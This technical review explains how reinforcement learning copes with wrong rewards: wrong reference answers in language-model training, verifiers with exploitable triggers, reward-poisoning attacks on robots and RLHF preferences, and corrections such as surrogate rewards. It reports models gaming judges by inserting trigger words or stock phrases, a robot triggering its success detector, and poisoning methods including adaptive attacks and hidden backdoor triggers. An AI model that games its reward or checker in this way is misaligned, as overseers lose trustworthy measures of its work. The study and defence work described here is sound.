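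In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reference answers that were all meant to be wrong. Its score on MATH-500 came within five points of the score after training on correct answers. Random rewards raised its score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families mostly did not show such gains.

One possible reason is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model has memorized many of the answers, almost any training that makes it present them properly could raise its score.

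Another problem is that some of the supposedly wrong reference answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had given, were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the reference answers by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

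To remove the correct answers, Zhu and Kang used the language model GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They discarded a "wrong" answer if a mathematical checker or a GPT-5 judge matched it to one on the list. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100 cases.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. Accuracy was 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. In a comparison of different mixtures of correct and wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

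The model trained only on wrong answers did better than the original when it had one attempt at each problem. It probably learned something about format, since a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box did at least as well. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the original, so it seems to have become more consistent without becoming better at mathematics.

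Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. In their second task, a model turns a question into a database query, and the verifier compares the query's result with that of a reference query. They checked 600 training examples from the public BIRD collection and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected examples. On a corrected test, the models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

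This is probably the most useful figure for practitioners, because nobody designed the errors for an experiment. But it comes from a set with an unusually high error rate, so it does not show how much harm a few wrong references would do.

### Random flips and lasting errors

*Rate or Fate?* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* seem to disagree about whether noise changes what a model finally learns. But the first paper flipped the verifier's verdicts at random, so an answer that was wrongly rejected could pass the next time, whereas a wrong reference answer leads to the same verdict every time. Zhu and Kang raise this objection to Lv and colleagues' experiment, arguing that rule-based verifiers are deterministic. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the two sides studied different kinds of noise.

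Calculating J separately for each question makes the difference clearer. Neither paper does this, so what follows is an inference from Rad and colleagues' equation. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so the FNR is 1. It passes a wrong answer only if that answer matches the reference. If a fraction f of the model's wrong answers match, the FPR is f, and

J = 1 − f − 1 = −f

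On that question, J is therefore negative if the model ever gives the wrong reference answer, and zero if it never does. As training makes this answer more common, f rises towards 1 and J falls towards −1.

Suppose that 80 of 100 reference answers are correct and 20 are wrong, and that half the model's wrong answers to those 20 questions match the reference. J is 1 on the first 80 questions and −0.5 on the other 20, for an average of 0.7. A verifier that makes random errors, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2 on every question, also has a J of 0.7, and a model trained with it should improve on all 100 questions. A model trained with the 100 reference answers should improve on 80 questions but get worse on the 20 with wrong references, and longer training would only reinforce those errors.

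By this reasoning, missed equivalents and incomplete tests are less dangerous, because neither can make J negative on its own. A checker that rejects some correct answers but never passes a wrong one has a J of 1 − FNR, and unit tests that pass every correct program but also some wrong ones have a J of 1 − FPR. This agrees with a result Gupta and Joshi describe, in which incomplete tests inflated training rewards without changing accuracy on new problems.

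Three later papers help test the inference. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once, deciding at random each time a problem came up. A reversal makes J equal to −1 for that problem, but only for that visit. If reversals happen with probability p, where p is now the noise rate, an answer's average advantage is its correct advantage multiplied by 1 − 2p, and this factor is positive for any p below one half.

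The average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890 without noise. It fell by less than one percentage point with up to 20% of groups reversed, by about two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. Runs varied enough that the true drop at 20% could be nearly three points, so these results are less reassuring than the paper's title. They do suggest that a negative J on a question does little harm if J is usually positive on the next visit.

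Reversing individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 with individual reversals, 0.883 with group reversals and 0.884 without noise. The difference may come from groups in which every answer fails. Reversing the whole group makes every answer pass, so the update is still zero. But if each of eight answers has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong program will earn a reward, and the update will then favour it over others that are no worse.

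In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, some of which had one of two types of wrong reference answer. The first type was text the model was very unlikely to produce, so J was effectively zero on those problems. The second was a wrong answer the model had just given, which made J negative. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8 before this training.

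| Share of wrong references | Answers the model almost never gives | Answers the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The results at 90% fit the inference. With only 80 correct references left, the model still improved if the wrong ones never earned a reward, but fell below its starting point if they did. The scores in between are harder to explain, because even with a negative J on 70% of the problems, the model finished ten points above where it started and only about two points below the model with the other type of error.

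Rad and colleagues' equation treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Learning to solve one equation correctly helps with others, including some whose references are wrong. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose on both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled problems. They describe the movement towards correct answers on the mislabelled problems as

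γ(1 − ρ)·G_c − ρ·G_n

Here ρ is the share of wrong references, G_c and G_n measure how strongly the correct and wrong references push the model, and γ measures how much learning carries over from one problem to another. If the two pushes are equally strong and γ is 0.5, correct answers become more likely as long as fewer than a third of the references are wrong.

Models can also tolerate wrong reference answers that stay the same throughout training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which should make J strongly negative. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject, scores on new problems stayed close to those from clean training when up to 30% of the reference answers were wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science. On graph problems they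 got worse at 50%, and so did Llama models.

J on a question therefore seems to be a better predictor of what the model learns about that question than of its test score. The test score also depends on how much the model learns from the other questions, which could explain why the same share of wrong references does much more damage in some studies than in others.

One of Zhu and Kang's results doesn't fit the inference. When they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, J should have been close to zero because the model would rarely give the same number. Yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the original model, a much worse result than they got by training on the model's own wrong answers, where J was clearly negative. Occasional chance matches may be the cause. If one of 16 answers earns a reward, its advantage is 3.9, so a few matches could have large effects.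 Yang and colleagues' unlikely text would produce hardly any such matches.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The equation can also fail when the verifier's errors depend on how an answer is written. Egashira and colleagues modified the checker in their arithmetic experiment to pass every correct answer and any answer containing a chosen word. The FNR was zero, so J could not be negative and the equation could not predict a decline. But when the word was "python", the model ended up answering 0.6% correctly, compared with 85.6% with an exact checker.

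Rad and colleagues' model treats all wrong answers alike, but this checker passed every answer containing "python" and otherwise passed only correct ones. At the start of training, only about 20% of answers were correct, so using the word was a much more reliable way to earn a reward. The language model learned to write Python-like code and then make up the output. Nearly all these answers were wrong, so accuracy collapsed.

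When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and then solve the problem as usual. At the end of training, about 64% of its answers were correct. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every reward was 1, so there were few differences in reward left to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes using the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would have with an exact checker. They tested this with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. To calculate the conditional advantage, a developer needs to know which answers are truly correct, but a sample from the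 original model would be enough.

False negatives did much less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the FNR was close to 1 at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

The trigger words in these experiments were artificial, but real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a language-model judge. The judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase about reasoning, and by the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

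## Deliberate manipulation of the reward

The language-model judge's weakness to stock phrases arose by accident, but an attacker can create a similar one on purpose and choose where to put it.

In reward poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the rewards during training. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker adds an amount δ to the environment's reward r at each step, and the agent learns from r + δ. The attacker does not directly alter the robot's movements or their physical results.

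Tampering with a trained policy's observations has an effect only until the attacker stops, but poisoning the reward during training does lasting damage to the policy, as the grease on the plug-inserting arm's lens did.

Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a fault in its own reward, can happen without an attacker. *SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security of robots that use large pretrained models, gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger its success detector instead of doing the task properly. An attacker can use this tendency by planting a fault for the agent to find.

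The agent may have no way to tell poisoning from an accident such as a smeared lens. But unlike a smear, an attacker can watch the training and respond to the agent, altering only the rewards that matter to the attack and stopping once it has succeeded. An attacker can also change the error rates, which undermines corrections that rely on knowing them.

### What attackers can reach, know and change

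An attacker who can reach only the sensors has to corrupt their readings by physical means. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment in which sound disturbed a camera's stabilising hardware, distorting the input to object-detection software. In another, false signals to a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, hid objects from a self-driving system at realistic high speeds. These attacks targeted perception, but a success detector that used the same sensor would receive the same false data.

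An attacker can manipulate the reward more directly through a robot's software. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which lets a robot's programs exchange messages. According to Gong and colleagues, researchers found ROS installations open to the internet, often without authentication, so a stranger could list a robot's sensors, read their data and send control messages. Another study showed that a doctored software package could steal a robot's security credentials, which would let an attacker send false sensor messages that looked authentic. A program that computed rewards from those messages would likely accept them.

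An attacker can manipulate the reward without breaking into the system when the reward comes from users. Recommendation systems, for example, learn from clicks and purchases. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that compliments a user and takes the mood of the reply as its reward. A hostile user could answer angrily and teach it to avoid compliments.

Zhang and colleagues point out that rewards in a stored data set are easier to poison than rewards that arrive during training, because the attacker can examine all the data before choosing what to alter. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers such an attack on stored human preferences, which developers use to train language models. Each record shows which of two answers a person preferred, so an attacker could do harm just by reversing some of the choices.

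Attackers also differ in what they know. In the studies that are hardest for the defender, the attacker knows how the task works, which algorithm the agent uses and the agent's current estimate of each action's value. In others, the attacker sees only the states, actions and rewards as they occur.

Researchers limit the attacker's budget by capping the change to any single reward, the number of rewards changed, or the total change over all of training. The type of cap affects what the results mean, because reversing one pass-or-fail verdict in a hundred alters very few rewards but changes each of them by the largest possible amount.

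An attacker may want the agent to fail in any way, or to learn one particular policy. Some attackers want the failure to stay hidden. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that manipulates rewards and actions so that a team of agents works normally until a chosen trigger appears in its surroundings. Tests that never included the trigger would miss the attack.

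### Why a small budget can be enough

The robot in the earlier example has two ways of gripping a plug, a good grip that succeeds in 60% of attempts and a poor one that succeeds in 50%. Suppose it tries each grip 200 times, then uses whichever has the higher average reward for the rest of a 10,000-attempt run. An attacker lowers the reward by 0.2 every time the robot tries the good grip but does not change the reward for the poor grip. The good grip's average reward falls to about 0.4.

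The rewards are changed by a total of 200 × 0.2 = 40. Random noise that added or subtracted 0.2 with equal probability on each of those 200 attempts would also total 40 if the signs are ignored.

| Change to the good grip's 200 rewards | Total alteration | Chance that the robot settles on the poor grip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 up or down at random | 40 | 3% |
| 0.2 down every time | 40 | 98% |

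The random changes mostly cancel out, but the attacker's changes all push in the same direction and affect the one comparison that determines what the robot does next. Once the robot has settled on the poor grip, the attacker doesn't need to change any more rewards, so only 2% of the 10,000 rewards are false.

If the reward must be 0 or 1, the attacker can get the same result by recording 40 of the good grip's roughly 120 successes as failures. The rewards still change by a total of 40, every reward has a normal value, and only 0.4% of the rewards in the run are wrong. A judge that missed a third of the successes with that grip would do the same damage by accident.

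Continued exploration helps the robot recover, but slowly. Suppose the attacker has stopped and the robot keeps using the good grip in 5% of attempts. The good grip's average is 0.4 over 200 attempts, so raising it to 0.5 takes another 200 correctly scored attempts averaging 0.6. Because only 5% of attempts use that grip, the robot needs about 4,000 more attempts in total to undo 40 false verdicts.

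### Attacks that respond to the learner

Zhang and colleagues work out how large an alteration must be to change what a Q-learning agent eventually learns, for tasks with a limited number of states and an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. An error of Δ at every step adds up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ), so no attack can keep a Q-value further than that from its correct value.

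Suppose the best action in some state is worth g more than the action the attacker wants. The attacker can at most lower the first by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the second by the same amount. The attack must therefore fail in the long run if

Δ < (1 − γ)·g/2

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack can succeed if

Δ > (1 + γ)·g/2

For the two grips, each attempt is a single decision, so γ is 0 and both limits equal half the gap, or 0.05. With γ = 0.9, the second limit is 19 times the first, and the theorems do not cover values between the two.

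Their main example is a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. The attack is certain to fail if the attacker can change each reward by at most 0.0069, and it can certainly succeed if that limit is above 0.132. In simulations, attacks also succeeded with a limit of 0.1.

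The safety guarantee is too weak for most robots. When every reward is 0 or 1, two actions can differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the safe limit on changes to each reward is at most 0.5. Switching a reward between success and failure changes it by 1, which exceeds that limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are worth much more than bad ones. That should help against an attacker who can change each reward by only a fixed amount, but not against one who can replace a success with a failure.

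They then compared attackers who use a fixed rule with attackers who adapt to the agent's current Q-values. They counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the agent had not yet adopted the attacker's policy. The count averaged 9,430 for a fixed rule with a limit of 0.2. It was 30 for an adaptive attack with a limit of 1, and 13 for an improved version.

Those figures exaggerate the value of adapting, since the adaptive attacker could also make much larger changes. When changes were limited to 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. But with a generous limit of 2 for both, the time needed grew exponentially with the number of positions for a fixed attack and linearly for an adaptive one. An adaptive attack can use false rewards to lead the agent into the right states, while a fixed attack depends on the agent reaching them by chance.

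The agent in these tests was also unusually easy to mislead, because its learning rate of 0.9 meant that a single reward replaced nine-tenths of the previous estimate. With a rate of 0.1, a false reward would have moved the estimate only a ninth as far. The attacker could also read every estimate at every step, which an outsider could hardly do on a real robot.

### Attacks with little inside knowledge

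*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes an attacker that doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the task works. Its only goal is to make the agent perform badly. It consistently applies a false reward function that makes certain arbitrarily chosen actions look worse than they are.

They use a maze to explain why this works. If the attacker makes one random direction unattractive at every point, then at some crossroads that direction will probably be the only one that leads to the exit, and the agent will never get out. In an open space, the agent can take a detour, so the same attack does little harm. For such cases they designed a second attack, which makes everything except an arbitrary choice of actions look bad.

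They tested both attacks on eight simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and moving two-legged and other bodies, using six learning algorithms in total. The attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of the rewards. For comparison, they also altered rewards at random times. In most cases, the random attack left the agent about as good as with no attack, while the other two usually made it much worse. Those two attacks failed in a few cases, such as when one algorithm was used to land a simulated spacecraft.

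The random attack fails because it lowers the average reward equally for every action, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length.

The attacks altered few rewards, but Xu and colleagues made each change larger than the average difference per step between the best and worst policies, because smaller changes might have had no effect. They limited the total change in any one episode to less than the difference between a perfect episode and a hopeless one. On a robot that receives one verdict per attempt, the equivalent would be reversing a few verdicts.

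Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an equally ignorant attacker a harder goal, which was to make the agent learn a particular policy. The attacker lowers the reward for other actions and leaves the reward for the desired ones unchanged. If the agent deviates from the desired policy on a fraction f of T steps, and no penalty exceeds Δ, then

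total alteration ≤ f·T·Δ

In one experiment, an agent learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill over 240,000 training steps, and an attacker can change the reward by up to 3 at each step. If the attacker penalized only deviations from the desired actions, and the agent deviated on 5% of steps, the changes would total at most 36,000. Adding a bonus of 3 for every desired action would raise that maximum to 720,000.

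The comparison gave both attackers the same total budget. The attacker who altered every reward ran out early, and the true rewards that followed contradicted the false ones. The attacker who only penalised other actions got better results, even when the budget ran out before training ended. By then the agent seldom tried those actions, so it was slow to discover that they were no longer penalised. The robot that abandoned its good grip had the same problem.

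Some of the imposed policies were good at the task, but such a policy can still serve the attacker. A delivery robot could reach every address on time while taking a route that suited the attacker, and someone who checked only its success rate would see nothing unusual.

### When a task resists poisoning

These studies show that poisoning can work, but not which tasks are safe from it. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give an exact test of whether an attack is feasible for tasks in which the reward and the probabilities of what happens next are weighted sums of known features of the situation and action. They call an attack feasible if its total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the cost per episode shrinks towards zero.

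The test looks for a false reward function that meets three conditions:

1. The rewards for the attacker's chosen policy stay as they are, so the attack costs nothing once the agent follows it.
2. Every other action looks worse by at least some margin.
3. The false rewards are still a weighted sum of the same features, with weights that are not too large.

If the largest possible margin is positive, an attack can succeed with little manipulation of the reward. Otherwise, the attacker has to keep manipulating the reward throughout training, even against an algorithm with no special protection.

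Suppose a robot can push a plug at slow, medium or fast speed, for average rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and it assumes that reward is a linear function of speed. An attacker can make the robot prefer the slow speed by leaving its reward at 0.4 and lowering the other two so that the line slopes downward. Making the robot prefer the medium speed would require keeping its reward at 0.5 while both of the others look worse, which is impossible because a straight line can't peak in the middle. At best, the attacker can flatten the line so that all three speeds tie at 0.5.

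This protection comes from the robot's simple assumption about speed. If the robot kept a separate estimate for each speed, the attacker could easily make medium speed look best. A neural network can also learn that medium speed is best, so the result may not apply to the systems most robots use. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximated some standard simulated tasks with learned features and found that the tasks classified as robust by the test were much harder to poison. They caution that the prediction applies to the approximation and may not hold for the original task.

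### Planning for the worst true reward

An agent that sees only poisoned rewards can still infer something about the true ones if it knows how the attacker chose the changes. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker knows the whole task and makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that makes a chosen policy outperform all others by a certain margin. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all the true reward functions that such an attack could have turned into the one it received.

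The two grips show how this works. The true averages are 0.6 for the good grip and 0.5 for the poor one, and the attacker wants the poor grip to lead by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this takes 0.1 from the good grip and gives 0.1 to the poor one, so the robot receives averages of 0.5 and 0.6. If it knows that the attacker's margin is 0.1, it can reason as follows:

1. The poor grip has the higher reward, so it must be the one the attacker would want.
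2. Its lead is exactly 0.1, as it would be after an attack. The true averages could therefore be 0.5 + x for the good grip and 0.6 − x for the poor one, where x is zero or more.
3. If the robot uses the poor grip in a fraction p of its attempts, its average true reward is p(0.6 − x) + (1 − p)(0.5 + x), which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.1p + (1 − 2p)x.
4. If p is more than a half, a large x makes this very low. If p is a half or less, the worst case is x = 0, which gives 0.5 + 0.1p. This is highest when p is a half.

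The robot should therefore use each grip half the time. It then earns 0.55 whatever x is, compared with 0.5 if it trusts the poisoned rewards and 0.6 if it knows the true ones. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't rule out this improvement, because the robot knows something about how the rewards were corrupted.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the policy chosen in this way scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a simulated task with four states, it raised the agent's score from −0.42 to 0.03, where the best possible score was 0.34. They also show that in some tasks, under some true rewards, the defended agent does worse than one that follows the attacker's policy.

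The defence also requires a good guess at the attacker's margin. If the robot assumes that the margin is at most 0.05, it takes a lead of 0.1 as proof that nobody interfered, and it uses the poor grip every time. If it assumes a margin of up to 0.1 and nobody attacked, it wastes half its attempts on the worse grip. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a larger margin, but must then make larger changes to the rewards.

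Sensor noise also makes the defence harder to use. The defence has to identify the actions whose disadvantage equals the margin, with a default tolerance of only 0.0001. To measure an average pass-or-fail reward that precisely, a robot would need about 25 million attempts with each grip. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned rewards, the defence still did better than no defence, but worse than it had without the noise. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but could do harm with clean ones. The defence also needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which few robots have.

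Filtering out suspicious rewards is much simpler. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, simulated an agent that controls a surface for reflecting radio signals towards receivers, and an attacker who alters the agent's rewards when it does well. Their defence caps extreme rewards and discards statistically unusual ones, and they report that it maintained the network's performance. This defence wouldn't help with pass-or-fail rewards, because a false pass looks exactly like a real one.

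A person reviewing video of the attempts could catch false verdicts that a filter would miss. The best attempts to check are those with actions the robot has since given up, because an efficient attacker alters the rewards for those actions. In the version of the grip example with 40 reversed verdicts, checking 20 attempts chosen at random from all 10,000 would find an error only about 8% of the time, while checking 20 of the 200 early attempts with the good grip would find one about 99% of the time.

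### From simulations to physical robots

The poisoning experiments described here all took place in simulation, where altering a reward takes one line of code. In a review of work from 2021 to 2025, Wu and colleagues report that most attacks on deep reinforcement learning alter the state and relatively few alter the reward. Gong and colleagues do not include reward poisoning in their categories of attack on robots. Their examples of data poisoning involve demonstrations and recorded actions, possibly because many of the robots they cover learn from demonstrations.

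The physical evidence is better for attacks on observations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed a patterned patch 18 centimetres square and stood it in view of the camera above a real robot arm. The arm's policy was OpenVLA, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers ran 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without.

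| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. In simulation, blurring or compressing the images barely weakened the attack. But the attacker needed information from inside the model and a recording of the start of an attempt to design the patch. More importantly, the attack targeted a policy that had finished training and did not alter any reward.

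A patch that made a reward model report success during training would be reward poisoning. Such an attack may well be possible, because many reward models are also built on vision-language models and take camera images as input. However, Wang and colleagues did not test this, and making a reward model give a falsely high score is a different task from making a robot arm miss a pot.

Zhang and colleagues cite the real-world case of Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release in 2016. Tay shows that strangers will corrupt a system that learns from them if they get the chance. But Tay was not a robot, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention a reward signal in their account of it. The threat to the rewards of physical robots is therefore inferred from simulations and from attacks on other parts of robots, and no known incident has demonstrated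 it.

The inference is weakest for an intruder who already controls the robot's software. They could command the motors or replace the policy, and would poison the reward mainly to make the damage look like a failure of learning. The inference is stronger when outsiders supply only the reward. A company might download a reward model, buy success labels from a contractor or let customers rate its robots' work. Any of these would allow someone to influence what the robots learn without having access to them.

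## Learning the task despite wrong rewards

A company that gets its rewards from a contractor or a downloaded model may have to train on them even though some are wrong. Training can still succeed if the company knows something about the errors, such as how often they occur or where they never occur. The No Free Lunch theorem rules out any method that works without such knowledge.

### Averaging out random error

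If the errors average to zero, the designer doesn't need to know anything else about them. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) train a second network to predict the reward in each situation, and the agent learns from this prediction instead of the observed reward. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and observed rewards, which pulls each prediction towards the average reward in similar situations.

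Averaging rewards over many visits can reduce noise much further than Q-learning does by itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q-learning reduces noise only about as much as averaging 19 rewards would, while averaging over 900 visits leaves about one-seventh as much noise.

Romoff and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and four simulated robots. In Breakout, two standard versions of a learning algorithm scored 252 and 275 with clean rewards, but only 7 and 11 with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.4. With reward estimation, the score fell only from 271 to 210. On the simulated robots, the method's average advantage was 29% with the least noise and 176% with the most. With clean rewards, it did about 8% worse than the better standard version, because the agent had to learn from imperfect estimates of rewards that were already accurate.

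They also replaced some rewards with zero at random, to simulate a judge whose only errors are false negatives. Reward estimation made little difference on average until 90% of the rewards were missing.

The benefit of reward estimation may depend on the algorithm. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the method with stronger noise on the same four bodies. It scored within about 5% of the standard algorithm on three and worse on the fourth. Their standard algorithm collected 4,000 steps before each update, which may have already averaged out much of the noise.

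The network that predicts the reward also needs more than the state as input. Some of the simulated robots lose reward for using their motors too hard, and a network can't learn that penalty from the state alone.

No amount of averaging removes bias. If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2, the predictions settle at 0.1 for a failure and 0.8 for a success. Wang and colleagues tried averaging alone with biased rewards on CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, and the agents generally did not find the best policy.

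### Correcting for known error rates

To remove the bias, Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, a corrected number whose average equals the true reward. A pass-or-fail judge requires two such numbers, a in place of an observed 1 and b in place of an observed 0:

1. The judge passes a success with probability 1 − FNR. The surrogate reward for a success must average 1, so (1 − FNR)·a + FNR·b = 1.
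2. The judge passes a failure with probability FPR. The surrogate reward for a failure must average 0, so FPR·a + (1 − FPR)·b = 0.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives J·(a − b) = 1, where J is 1 − FPR − FNR. The two numbers are therefore 1/J apart.
4. Putting this into the second equation gives b = −FPR/J, and so a = (1 − FPR)/J.

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7. An observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. Both averages come out right:

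success: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1.029 − 0.029 = 1

failure: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0.129 − 0.129 = 0

Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the same values as it would with true rewards, because the surrogates are correct on average. Each individual surrogate is still wrong, since true rewards are 0 or 1 and surrogates are never either.

This removes the incentive for a robot to hover above a socket, because hovering now earns an average of 0 no matter how long it lasts, while inserting the plug earns 1.

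The correction subtracts 0.1 from every observed reward and divides the result by 0.7. This enlarges the random scatter and the difference between the two grips by the same factor, so the robot still needs 275 attempts with each grip to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/J² because dividing by J multiplies the variance by that factor. By this bound, a judge with a J of 0.1 needs 100 times as many samples as a perfect one. With more than two reward levels, the factor is 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix C.

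Correcting the rewards can help more when there are several reward levels, because errors can then change which outcome has the highest average reward. Suppose a plug earns 0 if it is outside the socket, 1 if it is partly in and 2 if it is fully in. The gripper hides 60% of full insertions, and the judge scores those as 0. A full insertion then earns 0.8 on average, less than a partial one. The surrogate rewards leave 0 and 1 unchanged but replace an observed 2 with 5, so a full insertion averages 0.4 × 5 = 2, its true reward.

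For any number of levels, multiplying the inverse of C by the list of true reward values gives the surrogate rewards. A continuous reward must first be divided into intervals. Wang and colleagues used 17 intervals for a pendulum-balancing task, so C contained 289 probabilities. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but leave more probabilities to estimate.

### Estimating the error rates by majority vote

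Engineers seldom know the confusion matrix. Wang and colleagues estimate it during training, without any correct labels:

1. The program stores every reward it observes for each combination of state and action.
2. It takes the most common reward for each combination to be the true one.
3. It counts how often the other rewards occurred, which gives the estimated error rates.
4. It calculates surrogate rewards from these rates and updates them as more data arrive.

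If the judge scores the same failed plug position 25 times and passes it three times, the vote is for failure and the three passes count as false positives. Over many positions, the estimated false positive rate approaches 0.1.

The vote works only if the same action in the same state always has the same true reward. If a grip succeeds 60% of the time, the vote would label it a success, and the program would count its real failures as false negatives. Both error rates must also be below one half, which is stricter than requiring a positive J. A judge with no false positives and an FNR of 0.7 has a J of 0.3, which is enough for a language model to get better at programming, but the vote would label every success a failure.

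Errors that repeat on every visit are even worse. If a short circuit in the shower always produces the maximum reward, all the votes agree on that wrong reward, so the estimated error rate is zero.

In their own experiments, mostly on simple games, surrogate rewards worked well. On CartPole, where the maximum score is 200, a neural-network version of Q-learning scored 17 with the noisiest rewards in their main comparison. It scored 186 with surrogate rewards based on the true matrix and 189 with an estimated one. On five Atari games with 30% noise, surrogate rewards with an estimated matrix raised scores by an average of 81%, although the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. Most of these results came from only three training runs each, and the noise had exactly the form that the correction assumes.

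Chen and colleagues later got mixed results with the correction, using 50 runs per setting. On CartPole with 10% noise, the average score was 394 without correction, 340 with an estimated matrix and 264 with the true one. With 20% noise, both corrections helped. On two of the four simulated robot bodies, the correction did worse than no correction, even with the true matrix. They suggest that it may have performed poorly because it ignores the situation in which each reward occurred, and because they could not tune a scaling setting without access to the true rewards.

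### Estimating the error rates from labelled examples

A developer can also measure a judge's error rates by checking a sample of its verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) does this for agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing. The judge, a vision-language model called Qwen2-VL-7B, used only the instruction and the final screenshot to decide whether the agent had completed the task.

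They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them, 840 per operating system, to measure the judge's error rates against correct labels. They then trained an existing agent, UI-TARS, on the other tasks, using the same formula as Wang and colleagues:

surrogate reward = (verdict − FPR)/J

The table shows success rates on three separate benchmarks, with one model trained for each operating system.

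| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added an average of 5.1 percentage points, but only 1.4 to 2.0 points when a single model was trained for all three systems.

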